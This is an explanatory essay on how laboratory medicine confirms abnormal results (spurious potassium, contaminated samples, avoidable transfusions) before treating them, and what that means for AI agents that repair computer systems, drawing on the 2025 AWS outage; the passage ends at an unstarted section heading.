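# Confirm-before-treat rules from laboratory medicine, applied to autonomous system-repair agents

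## From a measurement to a treatment, and from an alert to a repair

Under a confirm-before-treat rule, a clinician checks an abnormal laboratory result before treating the patient for it. Such rules exist because some abnormal results are spurious, which means they do not reflect the patient's true state when the sample was taken. A repair agent is an AI system that reads data about a computer system, diagnoses faults and can change the system to fix them. It has a similar problem, because its data sometimes indicate faults that do not exist. How much of the medical practice applies to repair agents depends on how similar the two jobs are.

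*Severe Hyperkalemia With a Normal Electrocardiogram* (Kammawal and Kamawal, 2026) describes an elderly man who came to hospital tired and eating little. His potassium was 7.1 mmol/L, against a reference range of 3.5 to 5.0, and a repeat test gave 7.4. Potassium that high can cause fatal heart rhythms, yet his heart tracing and kidney function were normal. His white blood cell count was 168 billion per liter, where the upper limit is 11 billion. White cells in such patients are fragile, and they probably burst in the tube and released their potassium. The doctors then took blood from an artery and measured it whole, without letting it clot or spinning it in a centrifuge, and the result was 4.3. The man had pseudohyperkalemia, a high measured potassium in a patient whose blood potassium is not high, and the doctors withheld treatment. Insulin, one of the standard treatments, could have driven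 a normal potassium dangerously low.

*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes the computing case. AWS's systems run health checks, which are short automatic tests of whether a machine responds correctly, and remove from service any machine that fails. On the morning of October 20, 2025, in northern Virginia, the checking system brought new virtual servers into service before their network settings had fully reached them. Some checks then failed even though the load balancers (which spread traffic over many servers) and the servers behind them were healthy. The automation withdrew healthy machines, restored them when the next check passed, and withdrew them again. Customers saw connection errors. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic response, and the healthy machines returned to service.

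Someone at the hospital noticed that the number did not fit the patient and waited before acting, whereas the automation in Virginia acted on the reading before people stepped in.

### The laboratory testing process

*Bringing the clinical laboratory into the strategy to advance diagnostic excellence* (Lubin, Astles and colleagues, 2021) traces the standard model of laboratory testing to George Lundberg, who described the life cycle of a test in 1981. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention named it the "total testing process" five years later. The process starts with a doctor's question and ends with a doctor's decision, and the analyzer is used only for a short part in the middle. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* (Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues, 2020) goes through the steps one by one, and nearly every step can produce a wrong potassium result.

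The doctor ordering the test may select the wrong patient on the screen. Whoever draws the blood must then confirm the patient's identity with at least two identifiers and label the tube in the patient's presence. If the label is wrong, an accurate result may be attributed to the wrong patient. During collection, a clenched fist can raise the potassium in the sample, as can a trace of additive from another tube, because one common anticoagulant is a potassium salt. Blood drawn near a drip contains some of the infused fluid. On the way to the laboratory, delay and temperature alter some substances, and the pneumatic tubes that many hospitals use to move samples can rupture fragile cells.

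How a blood sample is prepared can also affect the result. *Pseudohyperkalemia* (Šálek, 2018) describes a 62-year-old woman with a blood disorder and a very high platelet count. Her first potassium result was 6.3 mmol/L. Plasma from a tube with an anticlotting agent gave 4.6, and whole blood from a syringe gave 3.4. These results are high, normal and slightly low by the reference range in the first case.

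The laboratory then takes the measurement. Laboratories monitor this step closely, running control samples to check that the method works, but these controls don't reveal the distortion that some antibodies in a patient's blood cause in certain tests. Before the value is released, staff or software compare it with the reference range and with the patient's earlier results (a delta check). They also alert the clinical team to critical values, which are so abnormal that the laboratory must report them at once. The clinician interprets the result and decides on treatment.

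Laboratory errors are usually grouped by when they occur. Preanalytical errors happen before anyone measures the sample, during ordering, identification, collection, labeling, transport or preparation. Analytical errors come from the measurement. Postanalytical errors happen afterward, when someone reviews, reports or interprets the value. Most errors that laboratories record are preanalytical.

Sources draw the borders between these phases differently. The international standard for laboratories, ISO's *Medical laboratories* (2022), ends the "pre-examination" phase when the examination begins. For the phase after the examination, it lists review, release, reporting and storage, but not treatment. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, puts the doctor's decision in a separate "post-post-analytical" phase, whereas Mrazek and colleagues count it as postanalytical.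 This broader definition suits a comparison with repair agents, because an agent may both interpret and treat.

Even the case of the man with the fragile white cells is hard to classify. Mrazek and colleagues discuss his condition under analysis, as a property of the specimen, while Kammawal and Kamawal list their case as a preanalytical error. The mechanism fits the second classification better, because the cells broke before the measurement and the analyzer correctly measured the potassium in the tube. John, Favaloro and colleagues (2025) found in *From errors to excellence* that the field has no universal definition of a laboratory error, so comparing percentages from different studies requires some care.

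Here, "spurious" describes any value that does not reflect the patient's condition, whatever the cause. *Hyperkalemia or Not?* (Stephan, Riede and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for falsely high potassium caused by hemolysis, and calls all falsely high potassium results "factitious". Hemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells, releases potassium and other contents into the sample and is the most common cause of these false results.

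### The repair agent's sequence

A repair agent works from telemetry, which consists of the metrics, logs, traces and health checks that report a system's state. Metrics are numbers over time, such as the share of requests that fail. Logs are written records of events. A trace follows a single request through the services that handle it. None of them gives a full view. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in network and computer operations, points out that different failures can produce similar patterns in the metrics, that logs are noisy and that traces cover only some of the traffic.

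When telemetry crosses a limit, an alert goes off and the agent starts diagnosing the problem. Bilal and colleagues give the example of a service that becomes slow after a routine software update. The agent looks up what changed recently and runs a few queries that should distinguish between possible explanations. It then chooses an action, perhaps undoing the update or shifting traffic elsewhere. The change should pass automatic policy checks before it takes effect, and it should reach a small part of the system first. Afterwards, the agent checks whether the service recovers.

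Two common repairs are rollback, which returns software or settings to an earlier state that worked, and failover, which moves work from a failing machine or site to another one. During the Virginia outage, Amazon's customer support site failed over to another region as designed, but customers still could not use it. The site could bypass its account-data system if that system gave no successful response, so a missing response would have done less harm than a false one. Instead, the system gave invalid responses, and the site acted on them and locked out legitimate users.

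Health checks deserve particular attention because many operations depend on them. An article from USENIX, the computing systems association, lists load balancing, service discovery (the directory by which programs find each other), alerting and change management among their uses. Health checks can also trigger repairs without a diagnosis. According to AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, its cloud can automatically replace servers that fail a check, but basic checks do not examine the software running on a server, so a server can pass and still be broken.

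The two sequences line up roughly as follows.

| In the laboratory | For a repair agent | What can go wrong for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order the test | Choose what to query | The query covers the wrong hour |
| Identify the patient, label the tube | Tie the reading to a machine | The data carry another machine's name |
| Collect the blood | Take the reading | The checker has no working network path |
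| Transport and prepare the sample | Carry and combine the data | Old data arrive as if they were current |
| Measure | Compute the value, compare it with a limit | The formula or the limit is wrong |
| Report and interpret | Raise the alert, diagnose | A plausible story fits the wrong cause |
| Treat | Change the system | The repair breaks something that worked |

The analogy is weakest in the middle of the sequence. A health check collects the sample and measures it in one step, so preanalytical and analytical errors cannot always be separated. As in the laboratory, though, a reading can be false for reasons that have nothing to do with the machine it describes.

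Of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues surveyed, eight used only tools that read from a system without changing it. The other five could propose changes or make limited ones. No study of these systems tested the full chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback, so there is least evidence about the stage where a wrong diagnosis starts to do damage.

### Four meanings of "confirm"

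People use "confirm" for at least four activities, and a rule that does not say which one it requires is nearly useless.

One check is to inspect the sample. The laboratory looks for hemolysis, clots or an underfilled tube, preferably by machine, since visual estimates of hemolysis are less reliable. An agent can check whether its data are recent, complete and from the right source. Inspection takes little effort, but it finds only the defects somebody thought to look for. The samples from the man with the potassium of 7.1 showed no sign of hemolysis, but their results were still wrong.

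A re-run means measuring the same sample again, or sending the same query to the same data source again. It will probably reveal an analyzer error, but if burst cells have already released potassium into the tube, both measurements will include it.

An independent sample is one collected separately from the first or, for an agent, a reading that arrives by a different path. It can expose errors that a re-run would repeat, but only if it avoids the step that caused them. Kammawal and Kamawal do not state whether the 7.4 came from the first tube or a new one, but the white cell count had risen to 178 billion by the repeat, which suggests fresh blood. If so, the second draw reproduced the error because the new blood was handled the same way as the old. The arterial sample resolved the question because it skipped the clotting and the centrifuge. Similarly, two dashboards that draw on the same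 faulty collector give an agent only one independent reading.

A disagreement between samples also needs interpretation. Stephan and colleagues classed a high potassium result as false when a second test the same day was normal. They concede that some of those patients may have had a brief but real rise, or a falsely low second result.

The remaining meaning is approval, in which somebody with authority agrees to the action. Bilal and colleagues describe what a human reviewer of an agent's plan should receive, including the proposed change, the checks already done, the conditions for a rollback and pointers to the evidence. They add that providing this information does not guarantee good approval. Approval settles who is responsible and whether the action is permitted, but it does not test whether the finding is true. A reviewer who sees only the failed health check that the agent saw will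 probably approve the agent's mistaken repair, just as a senior doctor who saw only "7.1, repeat 7.4" might well approve the insulin. A careful reviewer may ask for another measurement first, but then the confirmation comes from the measurement rather than the approval.

### Where the comparison is weak

The most obvious difference is time. Repeating a potassium test can mean another needle stick and a longer stay in the emergency department, drawbacks that *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* weighs against the benefit of repeating it. A computer can often take another reading within seconds. The default settings on one widely used system for running software allow about 30 seconds of failed checks before anything happens, according to *Health Checks and Readiness*. An agent therefore has less excuse than a doctor for acting on a single reading. But quick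 repeats are mostly re-runs, and in Virginia they made matters worse because the results flipped between failing and healthy, which overloaded the checking system. Waiting for more failures also keeps a broken machine in service longer, a trade-off that AWS describes in its guidance on setting these checks.

An engineer can also often reverse a repair by restoring yesterday's settings in minutes, whereas nobody can take back a dose of insulin. This makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence in computing, at least where the repair can be undone. Some repairs can't be undone, or can't be undone by the agent. The same Amazon outage had begun hours earlier, when an automatic clean-up deleted a set of network addresses that was still in use. The system's own automation could not repair the damage, and people had to correct it by hand.

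An attacker can also falsify telemetry on purpose, which is seldom a worry with a blood sample.

Scale is the difference that should concern designers most. A doctor who treats a patient for a false potassium result harms one person. Amazon's automation for the database service at the center of the outage maintains hundreds of thousands of address records in each region, and an agent with similar reach can repeat one mistake across thousands of machines before anyone checks. Engineers call the portion of a system that an action can affect the action's blast radius. After the outage, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. The limit caps the damage when the checks are wrong, though it doesn't make them more accurate.

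## How often an abnormal laboratory result is spurious

Hospital laboratories record errors in few of the results they report. *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors* (Lin et al., 2025) covers a core laboratory, the central unit that runs most of a hospital's routine tests. From January 2022 to May 2023, the laboratory reported 37.7 million results from about 11 million specimens. It had 87,317 errors, which affected 0.23% of the results and about 0.79% of the specimens. Of these errors, 98.4% occurred before testing (preanalytical), 1.1% after it (postanalytical) and 0.5% during it (analytical). Hemolysis, the rupture of red blood cells, accounted for 69.6% of all errors.

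The researchers combined three kinds of evidence: cases where a technologist had intervened manually, incident reports from hospital staff, and automatic reports from the laboratory's computer system. All three depend on a person or a software rule noticing a problem, so the count would miss a false result that looked plausible. It may also include bad samples that staff caught before a doctor saw any number. The 0.23% figure is therefore the rate of noticed errors, and the rate of false results that reach a doctor could be higher or lower.

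### Why the preanalytical share ranges from two thirds to 98%

Older studies put the preanalytical share much lower, at 61.9% to 68.2%. Mrazek and colleagues take this range from studies that Carraro and Plebani ran in an Italian hospital in 1996 and repeated in 2006. Carraro and Plebani looked for errors differently. In 2006, doctors and nurses in four departments spent three months closely reviewing every test result and noting any they doubted, and a laboratory physician visited daily to check those. The staff questioned 393 of 51,746 analyses, and the checks confirmed 160 errors.

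The two laboratories had similar rates of preanalytical error. About 99 of the 160 Italian errors were preanalytical, or 0.19% of analyses, compared with 0.23% of results for Lin and colleagues. But the Italian laboratory also had about 24 analytical errors, or 0.046% of analyses, which is nearly 40 times the rate in the newer study, and its postanalytical errors were more than 25 times as frequent. Preanalytical errors make up a larger share of the total in the newer study mainly because it found so few errors of other kinds.

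Better analyzers and electronic reporting may explain part of that. But a nurse who knows the patient can doubt a value that no software rule would flag, and a later search of the records will miss doubts that nobody wrote down. It isn't clear how much each explanation contributes, and two dozen analytical errors is a small sample.

Without hemolysis, the preanalytical share in the newer study only falls to 94.6%, so hemolysis is not the main reason for the difference. But it does make totals from different laboratories hard to compare, because each laboratory sets its own threshold for counting it. *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* reports a hemolysis rate of 0.28% of chemistry samples at its own institution, and cites another emergency department where 32% of samples had some degree of hemolysis. Mrazek and colleagues describe a survey of European laboratories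 in which 30% judged hemolysis and similar discolorations only by eye. In *Cost and Prevalence of Pre-Analytical Errors*, Rhoades, Kao and colleagues found that published rejection rates also vary widely, from 0.37% to 6.61% of samples. They work for Siemens Healthineers, which sells laboratory analyzers.

A further objection is that a simple tally of errors ignores how many patients each one affects. Westgard (2014), in *A New Look at Italian Error Rates*, cites a large Italian laboratory where 1.04% of samples were hemolyzed and 1.4% of internal quality-control results were unacceptable. Westgard argues that a hemolyzed tube affects one patient, whereas a failed control can cast doubt on a whole shift's results. The objection is fair, though the comparison is rough. The two percentages have different denominators, and a failed control also warns staff, which gives them a chance to hold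 the results back.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 million tests in *Factors associated with analytical errors in blood chemistry tests*. Staff had re-run 58,637 of them, about 0.3%, because the value was alarming or differed sharply from the patient's earlier results. Only 1.66% of the re-run tests showed an analytical error, meaning an error in the measurement itself. The rate ranged from 0.04% for a common liver enzyme to nearly 20% for carbon dioxide. However, a re-run does not reveal most preanalytical errors, so the other 98% of results were not necessarily correct.

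### Potassium in the emergency department

Stephan and colleagues came close to measuring what share of high potassium results are false at University Hospital Basel. Over three years, they identified 2,440 emergency patients whose first potassium was 5.0 mmol/L or more and whose doctor ordered a second test on the same day. The second result was also high in 1,576 patients (65%) and normal in 864 (35%). Of the first samples from those 864 patients, 597 (69%) showed hemolysis.

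The researchers could not explain the other 267. In some, the potassium may have come from cells other than red cells, such as the platelets and white cells in the cases described earlier, or muscle cells. *A case of severe pseudohyperkalaemia due to muscle contraction* describes a child whose potassium appeared dangerously high although the sample showed no hemolysis.

The size of the first potassium result was a poor guide to whether it was true. The median was 5.4 in both the true and false groups. The groups differed only at the extreme, where the highest false result was 29.9, far beyond what a living person could have, and the highest true result was 10.3.

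The 35% figure may be too high or too low, because the study includes only patients whose doctors ordered a repeat test. If doctors mostly repeat results they doubt, the false share among all high results is lower than 35%. But doctors may also send obviously low-risk patients home without a second test, which would leave false results out of the count. Doctors did this in 35 cases in the American study of hemolyzed potassium.

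Potassium may also have truly fallen between the two samples, as Stephan and colleagues concede, and their published methods don't mention excluding patients who were treated in between. Many of the first results were also only slightly high (the cutoff was 5.0 and the median 5.4), and ordinary variation can turn a 5.0 into a 4.9 without any mistake. A stricter count would include only the patients with a hemolyzed first sample and a normal second one, who make up 24% of the 2,440. Even that is not a firm lower limit, because hemolysis in a sample doesn't prove that the patient's potassium was normal, and they report no hemolysis rate for the patients whose potassium stayed high.

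The share of abnormal results that are false can also be far higher than in Basel. *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* followed 66 adults under 65 with a high potassium in a hemolyzed sample. They had normal kidney function and no known blood cancer, took no drugs that alter potassium, and received no treatment before the second test. Their median potassium was 5.8 at first and 3.9 about two and a half hours later. None had a high potassium on the repeat, although with so few patients, the true rate in such a group could still be as much as 6%.

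### From all results to the abnormal ones

An error rate of 0.23% and a false share of 35% can both be correct, because one is a fraction of all results and the other a fraction of high results. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a condition in the light of a test result, connects the two kinds of rate. Let *p* be the share of patients whose potassium is truly high, *s* the chance that such a patient gets a high result, and *f* the chance that any other patient gets a high result anyway. The share of high results that are false is then

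f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

In an illustrative case with numbers chosen to match the Basel share, 300 of 10,000 potassium results come from patients whose potassium is truly high, and the test reports all 300 as high. Of the other 9,700 results, 1.67%, or 162, are falsely high. Doctors therefore see 462 high results, of which 162, or 35%, are false, even though only 1.6% of the 10,000 results are wrong.

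The outcome depends heavily on how common the condition is. In the table, the 1.67% stays fixed and only the number of patients whose potassium is truly high changes.

| Truly high, per 10,000 results | Falsely high | Share of high results that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 167 | 85% |
| 300 | 162 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 13% |

A laboratory with a constant error rate could therefore send mostly false alarms to a clinic for healthy young adults and mostly true ones to a kidney ward. This is one reason the results for low-risk patients in the American study differed so much from those for the patients in Basel. The other is that the American study included only hemolyzed samples.

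Bayes' rule explains only part of the gap between the two studies. In the example, 1.6% of all results are falsely high, about seven times the error rate that Lin and colleagues recorded. If only 0.23% of all results were falsely high, 23 of 323 high results would be false, or 7%.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of test and department. The 0.23% is an average over every kind of test, including many that hemolysis barely affects, whereas potassium is among the tests it affects most. Emergency samples also hemolyze more often. Staff in Basel drew blood through catheters, and Mrazek and colleagues cite a comparison in which 14.6% of samples from catheters were hemolyzed, compared with 2.7% of those from butterfly needles. The limitations of the Basel study may also explain some of the difference.

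The relevant error rate for a confirm-before-treat rule is the rate among abnormal results, because those are the results that lead to treatment. A low error rate across all results doesn't show that the rate among abnormal ones is also low. The same applies to a repair agent, which responds only to the small share of readings that cross a limit.

### How the false values arise

The direction of an error depends on its mechanism, and so does the chance that anyone notices it.

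Hemolysis mostly pushes results up. According to *Pathophysiology and causes of hyperkalemia*, 98% of the body's potassium is inside cells, so a few burst red cells can noticeably raise the small amount outside them. A thin needle, strong suction, hard shaking or poor centrifugation can burst the cells. Iron and certain enzymes leak out along with the potassium, so a rise in all of them together suggests hemolysis. Besides causing false alarms, the leak can hide a dangerously low potassium level by raising it into the normal range.

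Mrazek and colleagues collected laboratory figures in which hemolysis affected up to 2.2% of samples. Hemolysis is harder to spot in whole blood because intact red cells hide the color of the fluid. Wu, Levy and colleagues (2025) note in *Handling Hemolytic Blood Samples from High-Risk Clinical Areas* that emergency departments and intensive care units, where hemolysis is common, often test whole blood on bedside analyzers. These analyzers have only recently become able to detect hemolysis.

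Delay changes a sample even if no cells burst. Blood cells in a tube keep consuming glucose, so the measured glucose falls. They also keep potassium inside with a pump that needs energy. Cold slows the pump, and potassium leaks out. Boo and colleagues (2020) list delayed processing and low temperature among the causes of falsely high potassium. Mrazek and colleagues report that some substances change within an hour of collection. They found that up to 3.4% of samples were unsuitable because of timing and up to 1.2% because of temperature.

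In an audit of samples from family doctors in York, England, Jones (2018) found a potassium of 5.5 or more in 1.1% of results in June 2017 and 2.3% that December. The rate of true high potassium is unlikely to double between summer and winter. If it was the same in both months, about half of December's high results were false, and perhaps more, because some of June's may have been false too. Two months at one laboratory are weak evidence, but this estimate doesn't rely on repeat tests, so it avoids the main weakness of the Basel study.

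Contamination by a tube additive can produce results that look like a medical emergency. The additive is usually potassium EDTA, an anticoagulant that works by binding calcium. If some of it gets into a tube meant for chemistry tests, measured potassium rises and measured calcium falls. *EDTA sample contamination is common and often undetected* (2009) reports that magnesium and zinc may also fall, and that staff easily recognize gross contamination but often miss small amounts.

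Measuring EDTA directly finds many more contaminated samples than staff notice. Mrazek and colleagues cite reported contamination in up to 0.02% of samples. When one laboratory measured EDTA in every routine chemistry sample for a week, it found contamination in 22 of 4,789 (0.46%) and judged that staff would have caught only seven. The rate is higher among abnormal results. Five hospital laboratories tested samples with a potassium above 6.0 and found EDTA in 4.1% of them.

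EDTA can also cause a false result in the tubes meant to contain it, which laboratories use for blood counts. In a small minority of people, it makes the platelets in the sample clump. An automated counter may then count each clump as a single particle, so the platelet count is falsely low. If the counter counts clumps as white cells, the white cell count is falsely high. The patient's platelets are normal in number and do not clump in the body.

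The effect of intravenous fluid in a sample follows from simple mixing. If fluid makes up a fraction *m* of the sample, then

measured value = (1 − m) × true value + m × concentration in the fluid

Normal saline (salt water) contains no potassium and 154 mmol/L of chloride, so a sample that is 10% saline turns a potassium of 4.0 into 3.6 and a chloride of 102 into about 107. Sugar solutions distort results more because they contain about 5,000 mg of glucose per deciliter. At 10%, a normal glucose of 100 becomes 590, which looks like severe diabetes. Lactated Ringer's, which is closer to blood in composition, has a potassium of 4, so it barely changes that result and the contamination is harder to detect.

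In *Impact and frequency of IV fluid contamination on basic metabolic panel results*, Spies and Farnsworth (2024) simulated this kind of mixing on 928,742 real metabolic panels, each a set of eight common chemistry tests. If saline made up 10% of the sample, 51% of calcium results and 21% of potassium results would carry the wrong flag, for example "low" when the patient's level was normal. Contamination can also hide disease, since 6.7% of truly high potassium results would look normal. The hospital laboratory's staff mostly noticed heavier contamination. In the samples they caught, fluid typically made up 18% of the volume when it contained sugar and 24% when it did not.

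Estimates of how often intravenous fluid contaminates specimens differ by a factor of about a hundred. Shean, Maucione and Spies (2025), in *Intravenous fluid-induced specimen contamination and detection strategies in clinical laboratories*, give an average of 0.01% from laboratories' own reports and about 1% from expert opinion. In one year they describe, a machine-learning model flagged 2.5% of metabolic panels as possibly contaminated, while the usual checks caught 0.1%.

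Some of the model's extra flags are probably false alarms. In *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025), the model wrongly flagged 0.7% of clean panels in its internal validation data. At that rate, false alarms would make up more than a quarter of the 2.5%. The remaining flags would still be many times what staff caught, but no definitive test exists to check them. If that remainder is even roughly right, counts of noticed errors, such as the 0.23% from Lin and colleagues, leave out much of this kind of contamination.

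Fluid lines can also contain heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. Traces of it make blood in the tube appear to clot too slowly. Shean and colleagues cite a study estimating that heparin contaminated 1.4% of samples for one clotting test, in patients who were not taking anticoagulants.

A mislabeled tube can produce an error in any direction. In *New insights in preanalytical quality*, Plebani, Scott and colleagues put identification errors at no more than 0.1% of samples.

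Antibody interference affects immunoassays, which use antibodies to capture the substance they measure and include many hormone tests. Some patients have antibodies that bind to the test's antibodies. These can make the result falsely high by linking the test's antibodies together, or falsely low by blocking them. Mrazek and colleagues cite estimates of under 2% and up to 4% for the share of immunoassay results affected. Control samples don't reveal the problem because they don't contain the patient's antibodies. The false value may also fit the patient's symptoms. Testing a fresh sample by the same method is likely to give the same false value, because the antibodies can stay in the blood for a long time.

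## What happens when a spurious result is treated

Many spurious results do no harm because nobody acts on them. When a doctor treats one, the patient takes on the risks of a drug, an operation or a transfusion without any benefit. The treatment may also push a normal value out of range, and a real illness can go unnoticed in the meantime.

### Treatment for a falsely high potassium

Neupane, Sharma and Dangal (2018), in *Pseudohyperkalemia: Hyperkalemia Cocktail or Alternative Diagnosis*, describe a 91-year-old woman with chronic lymphocytic leukemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. She came to hospital with nausea and vomiting a day after her first chemotherapy. Her white cell count was 210 billion per liter, but her potassium was 4.6 mmol/L and her kidney function was normal.

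Overnight she became short of breath, and staff moved her to intensive care. A repeat potassium test gave 6.6, and another three hours later gave 8.5. Her heart tracing showed none of the changes typical of a level that high. The doctors gave her calcium, insulin with sugar, inhaled albuterol (which moves potassium into cells), a diuretic and a resin that binds potassium in the gut. The results stayed around 8 for most of the day. When one reached 9.1, the doctors decided on emergency dialysis.

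Right after four hours of dialysis, her heart began to race at 130 beats a minute. Her potassium was now 3.0, below the normal range. The doctors gave her potassium and a heart drug, and her normal rhythm returned, but blood tests showed the strain had injured her heart muscle. Her potassium then stayed between 3.5 and 4.7 for six days, and she went home.

The doctors chose dialysis because the high potassium seemed "refractory", meaning that it resisted treatment. They took the lack of response as a sign of severe disease. It was also evidence against the result, because drugs given to a patient cannot remove potassium that leaks from cells in a tube. Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a high result has a 65% chance of being true, as in the Basel emergency department, and that treatment fails to lower the number in 20% of true cases and 90% of spurious ones. After a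 failure, the chance that the result is true is

(0.65 × 0.2) / (0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.9) = 29%

The two failure rates are invented, but the chance falls whenever failure is more common with spurious results than with true ones.

Neupane and colleagues list other clues that the doctors missed: her kidney tests stayed normal, she kept producing urine, and her heart tracing did not change. None of these clues is conclusive on its own. Shrestha, Rijal and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudohyperkalemia Associated With Leukemia*, warn that the tracing can look normal when a true rise in potassium is slow. A true rise was also plausible in this patient because chemotherapy can make cancer cells burst inside the body.

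A quick test on whole blood might have prevented the dialysis. In Shrestha and colleagues' own patient, a 73-year-old man with leukemia, the laboratory measured a potassium of 6.7 on the day he was due to go home. His doctors immediately ran a bedside test, which gave 4.1, and did not treat him. When he was later readmitted, the laboratory's result was above 10.0 and a simultaneous bedside test gave 4.3.

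The 91-year-old woman had no such paired test before her dialysis. Her one arterial sample came afterward and agreed with the laboratory's result, so pseudohyperkalemia is very likely but not proved. It is also uncertain whether low potassium set off her racing heart, because she was already short of oxygen and albuterol can speed up the heart too.

### When a false result responds to treatment

A result that improves with treatment can still be false. *Pseudohyperkalemia and the Need for Imperative Caution* (Onuigbo and Ross, 2021) describes an active 77-year-old woman with normal kidney function whose potassium had been slightly high in most tests for five years. She restricted her diet, tracked her potassium intake, and took a diuretic until it made her itch. A second diuretic, at a doubled dose, caused nausea and severe abdominal pain, but it also lowered her potassium result from 5.7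 to 4.3, which looked like success. When she stopped taking it, the result rose to 5.6, and her doctors prescribed patiromer, a drug that binds potassium in the gut.

Three months later she went to an emergency department with a numb tongue and a swollen leg. A blood count, apparently her first since 2001, showed far too many red cells and platelets. She had polycythemia vera, a bone marrow cancer. Her potassium tests had used serum, the fluid that remains after blood clots, and platelets release potassium during clotting. When the doctors tested serum and unclotted plasma at the same time, her potassium was 5.2 in the serum and 3.9 in the plasma.

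The measured value in such a patient is the true potassium plus whatever the cells release in the tube, so a drug that lowers the true potassium also lowers the measured value. If the gap of 1.3 between her serum and plasma was the same a few months earlier, her true potassium was about 3.0, which is too low, when the measured value was a reassuring 4.3. This estimate is rough because the gap probably changed with her platelet count. Onuigbo and Ross say they don't know how low her potassium went, since nobody measured plasma potassium at the time.

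Their other patient, a 40-year-old man with sickle cell disease, arrived with a true potassium of 7.4, failing kidneys and an abnormal heart tracing. By his third week in hospital his kidneys had recovered, but his serum potassium was 6.7 despite a daily potassium binder, a diuretic and a special diet. The doctors began emergency treatment again. They suspected the result because that morning's heart tracing was normal. A paired test gave 5.8 in serum and 5.2 in plasma, and they stopped the binder after one to two weeks. His earlier, real illness had made the later results easy to believe. His paired test is less decisive than the woman's, because 5.2 is still slightly high and a gap of 0.6 would explain only part of a reading of 6.7.

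### Unnecessary transfusions

Hospitals in the UK report transfusion errors and reactions to a scheme called SHOT (Serious Hazards of Transfusion). In the *Avoidable Transfusions* chapter of SHOT's annual report on 2025, Booth, Bolton-Maggs and Rosa count 135 transfusions that might have been avoided entirely. Staff had based 50 of them on inaccurate results. The table compares these figures with those in the chapters of the same title on 2024 (Booth, Bolton-Maggs and Rosa, 2025) and 2023 (Booth, Bolton-Maggs and Carter-Graham, 2024). Some rows combine several categories because the categories changed from year to year.

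| Source of the inaccurate result | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample diluted by intravenous fluid | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| Laboratory error or unexplained error | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Blood gas machine or other bedside device | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Another patient's blood or result | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Clumped platelets or clotted sample | 4 | 8 | none listed |
| Old result | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Result misread, miscopied or misreported | none listed | 3 | 4 |
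| Total | 31 | 49 | 50 |

Some of these results were not spurious in the sense used here. Of the 2025 results, the four old ones and the four that staff misread or passed on wrongly may well have been correct when the laboratory measured them. Without these eight, spurious results account for 42 of the 135 avoidable transfusions, or 31%.

The rise since 2023 may partly reflect better reporting. In 2024, a blood shortage and a public inquiry into infected blood drew attention to unnecessary transfusions, and Booth and colleagues think this may have contributed to that year's increase in reports.

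In one of the 2025 cases, the laboratory phoned a surgical unit to report a hemoglobin of 67 g/L. Hemoglobin is the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, and doctors often use its level to decide whether to give a transfusion. A consultant told a junior doctor to authorize two units of red cells. An hour later, a blood gas test gave 96, which matched the patient's usual level. The junior doctor filed the new result but did not question the transfusion. During the second unit, a nurse noticed the discrepancy and raised it with the laboratory scientist on duty. Staff paused the transfusion and took another sample, which gave 110. The first sample had come from the arm receiving intravenous fluid. If the patient's true level was 96 at that point, fluid made up about 30% of the sample.

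Staff therefore had evidence against the first result before they finished acting on it. SHOT's *Avoidable, Delayed and Under or Overtransfusion (ADU) Case Studies* (2026) includes a starker example. A family doctor's blood test on a nursing home resident gave a dangerously low platelet count of 6 billion per liter because the tube contained someone else's blood. The resident went to hospital for a platelet transfusion. The hospital repeated the test first and got a normal count of 186 billion per liter, but the admitting doctor gave her the platelets without looking at the repeat result.

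In a case from the 2023 chapter, a leukemia patient's platelet count fell sharply overnight. The analyzer flagged possible platelet clumps, but the laboratory released the result. Staff prepared a blood film, a smear of blood examined under a microscope, but nobody looked at it until the next day, after the patient had received a platelet transfusion. The film showed clumping, and the number of platelets looked normal. Another sample that day also gave a low count. This time staff made no film, and the patient received more platelets. The count afterward was 232.

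Leukemia often lowers the platelet count, so the false result fitted the diagnosis. The new sample did not reveal the error, probably because the platelets clumped again in the same kind of tube. A count that stays low after a transfusion can also look like a reason for another, much as the 91-year-old woman's potassium result looked like a reason for dialysis.

An identification error can put two patients at risk. In 2024, a nurse drew blood from two patients on a ward and labeled each one's tubes with the other's name. One patient's hemoglobin seemed to have dropped from 90 to 70, and that patient received two units of red cells. The next day, a pharmacist reviewing other results from the same draw thought they looked wrong. The other patient's hemoglobin was 77 on a repeat test and did not require a transfusion, but the swap could have hidden a level low enough to need one.

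SHOT recorded no deaths or major morbidity (serious lasting or life-threatening harm) among the avoidable transfusions of 2025, but it counts an avoidable transfusion that causes a reaction under the reaction instead. Booth and colleagues say that some of the deaths and serious harm in other chapters followed potentially avoidable transfusions, but they do not say how many of those began with an inaccurate result.

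SHOT's case collection has one possible example. A woman in her 90s who weighed 50 kg received two units for a hemoglobin of 76 g/L, and afterward her level was 160. More than a day later she developed an irregular heartbeat and heart failure, and she died. SHOT lists the transfusion as a possible contributor alongside other medical problems, and says a single unit would have been enough. But a unit usually raises hemoglobin by around 10 g/L, perhaps a little more in someone so small. Two units would not raise it by 84, so at least one of the two results was probably wrong.

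### Cancer treatment after false hCG results

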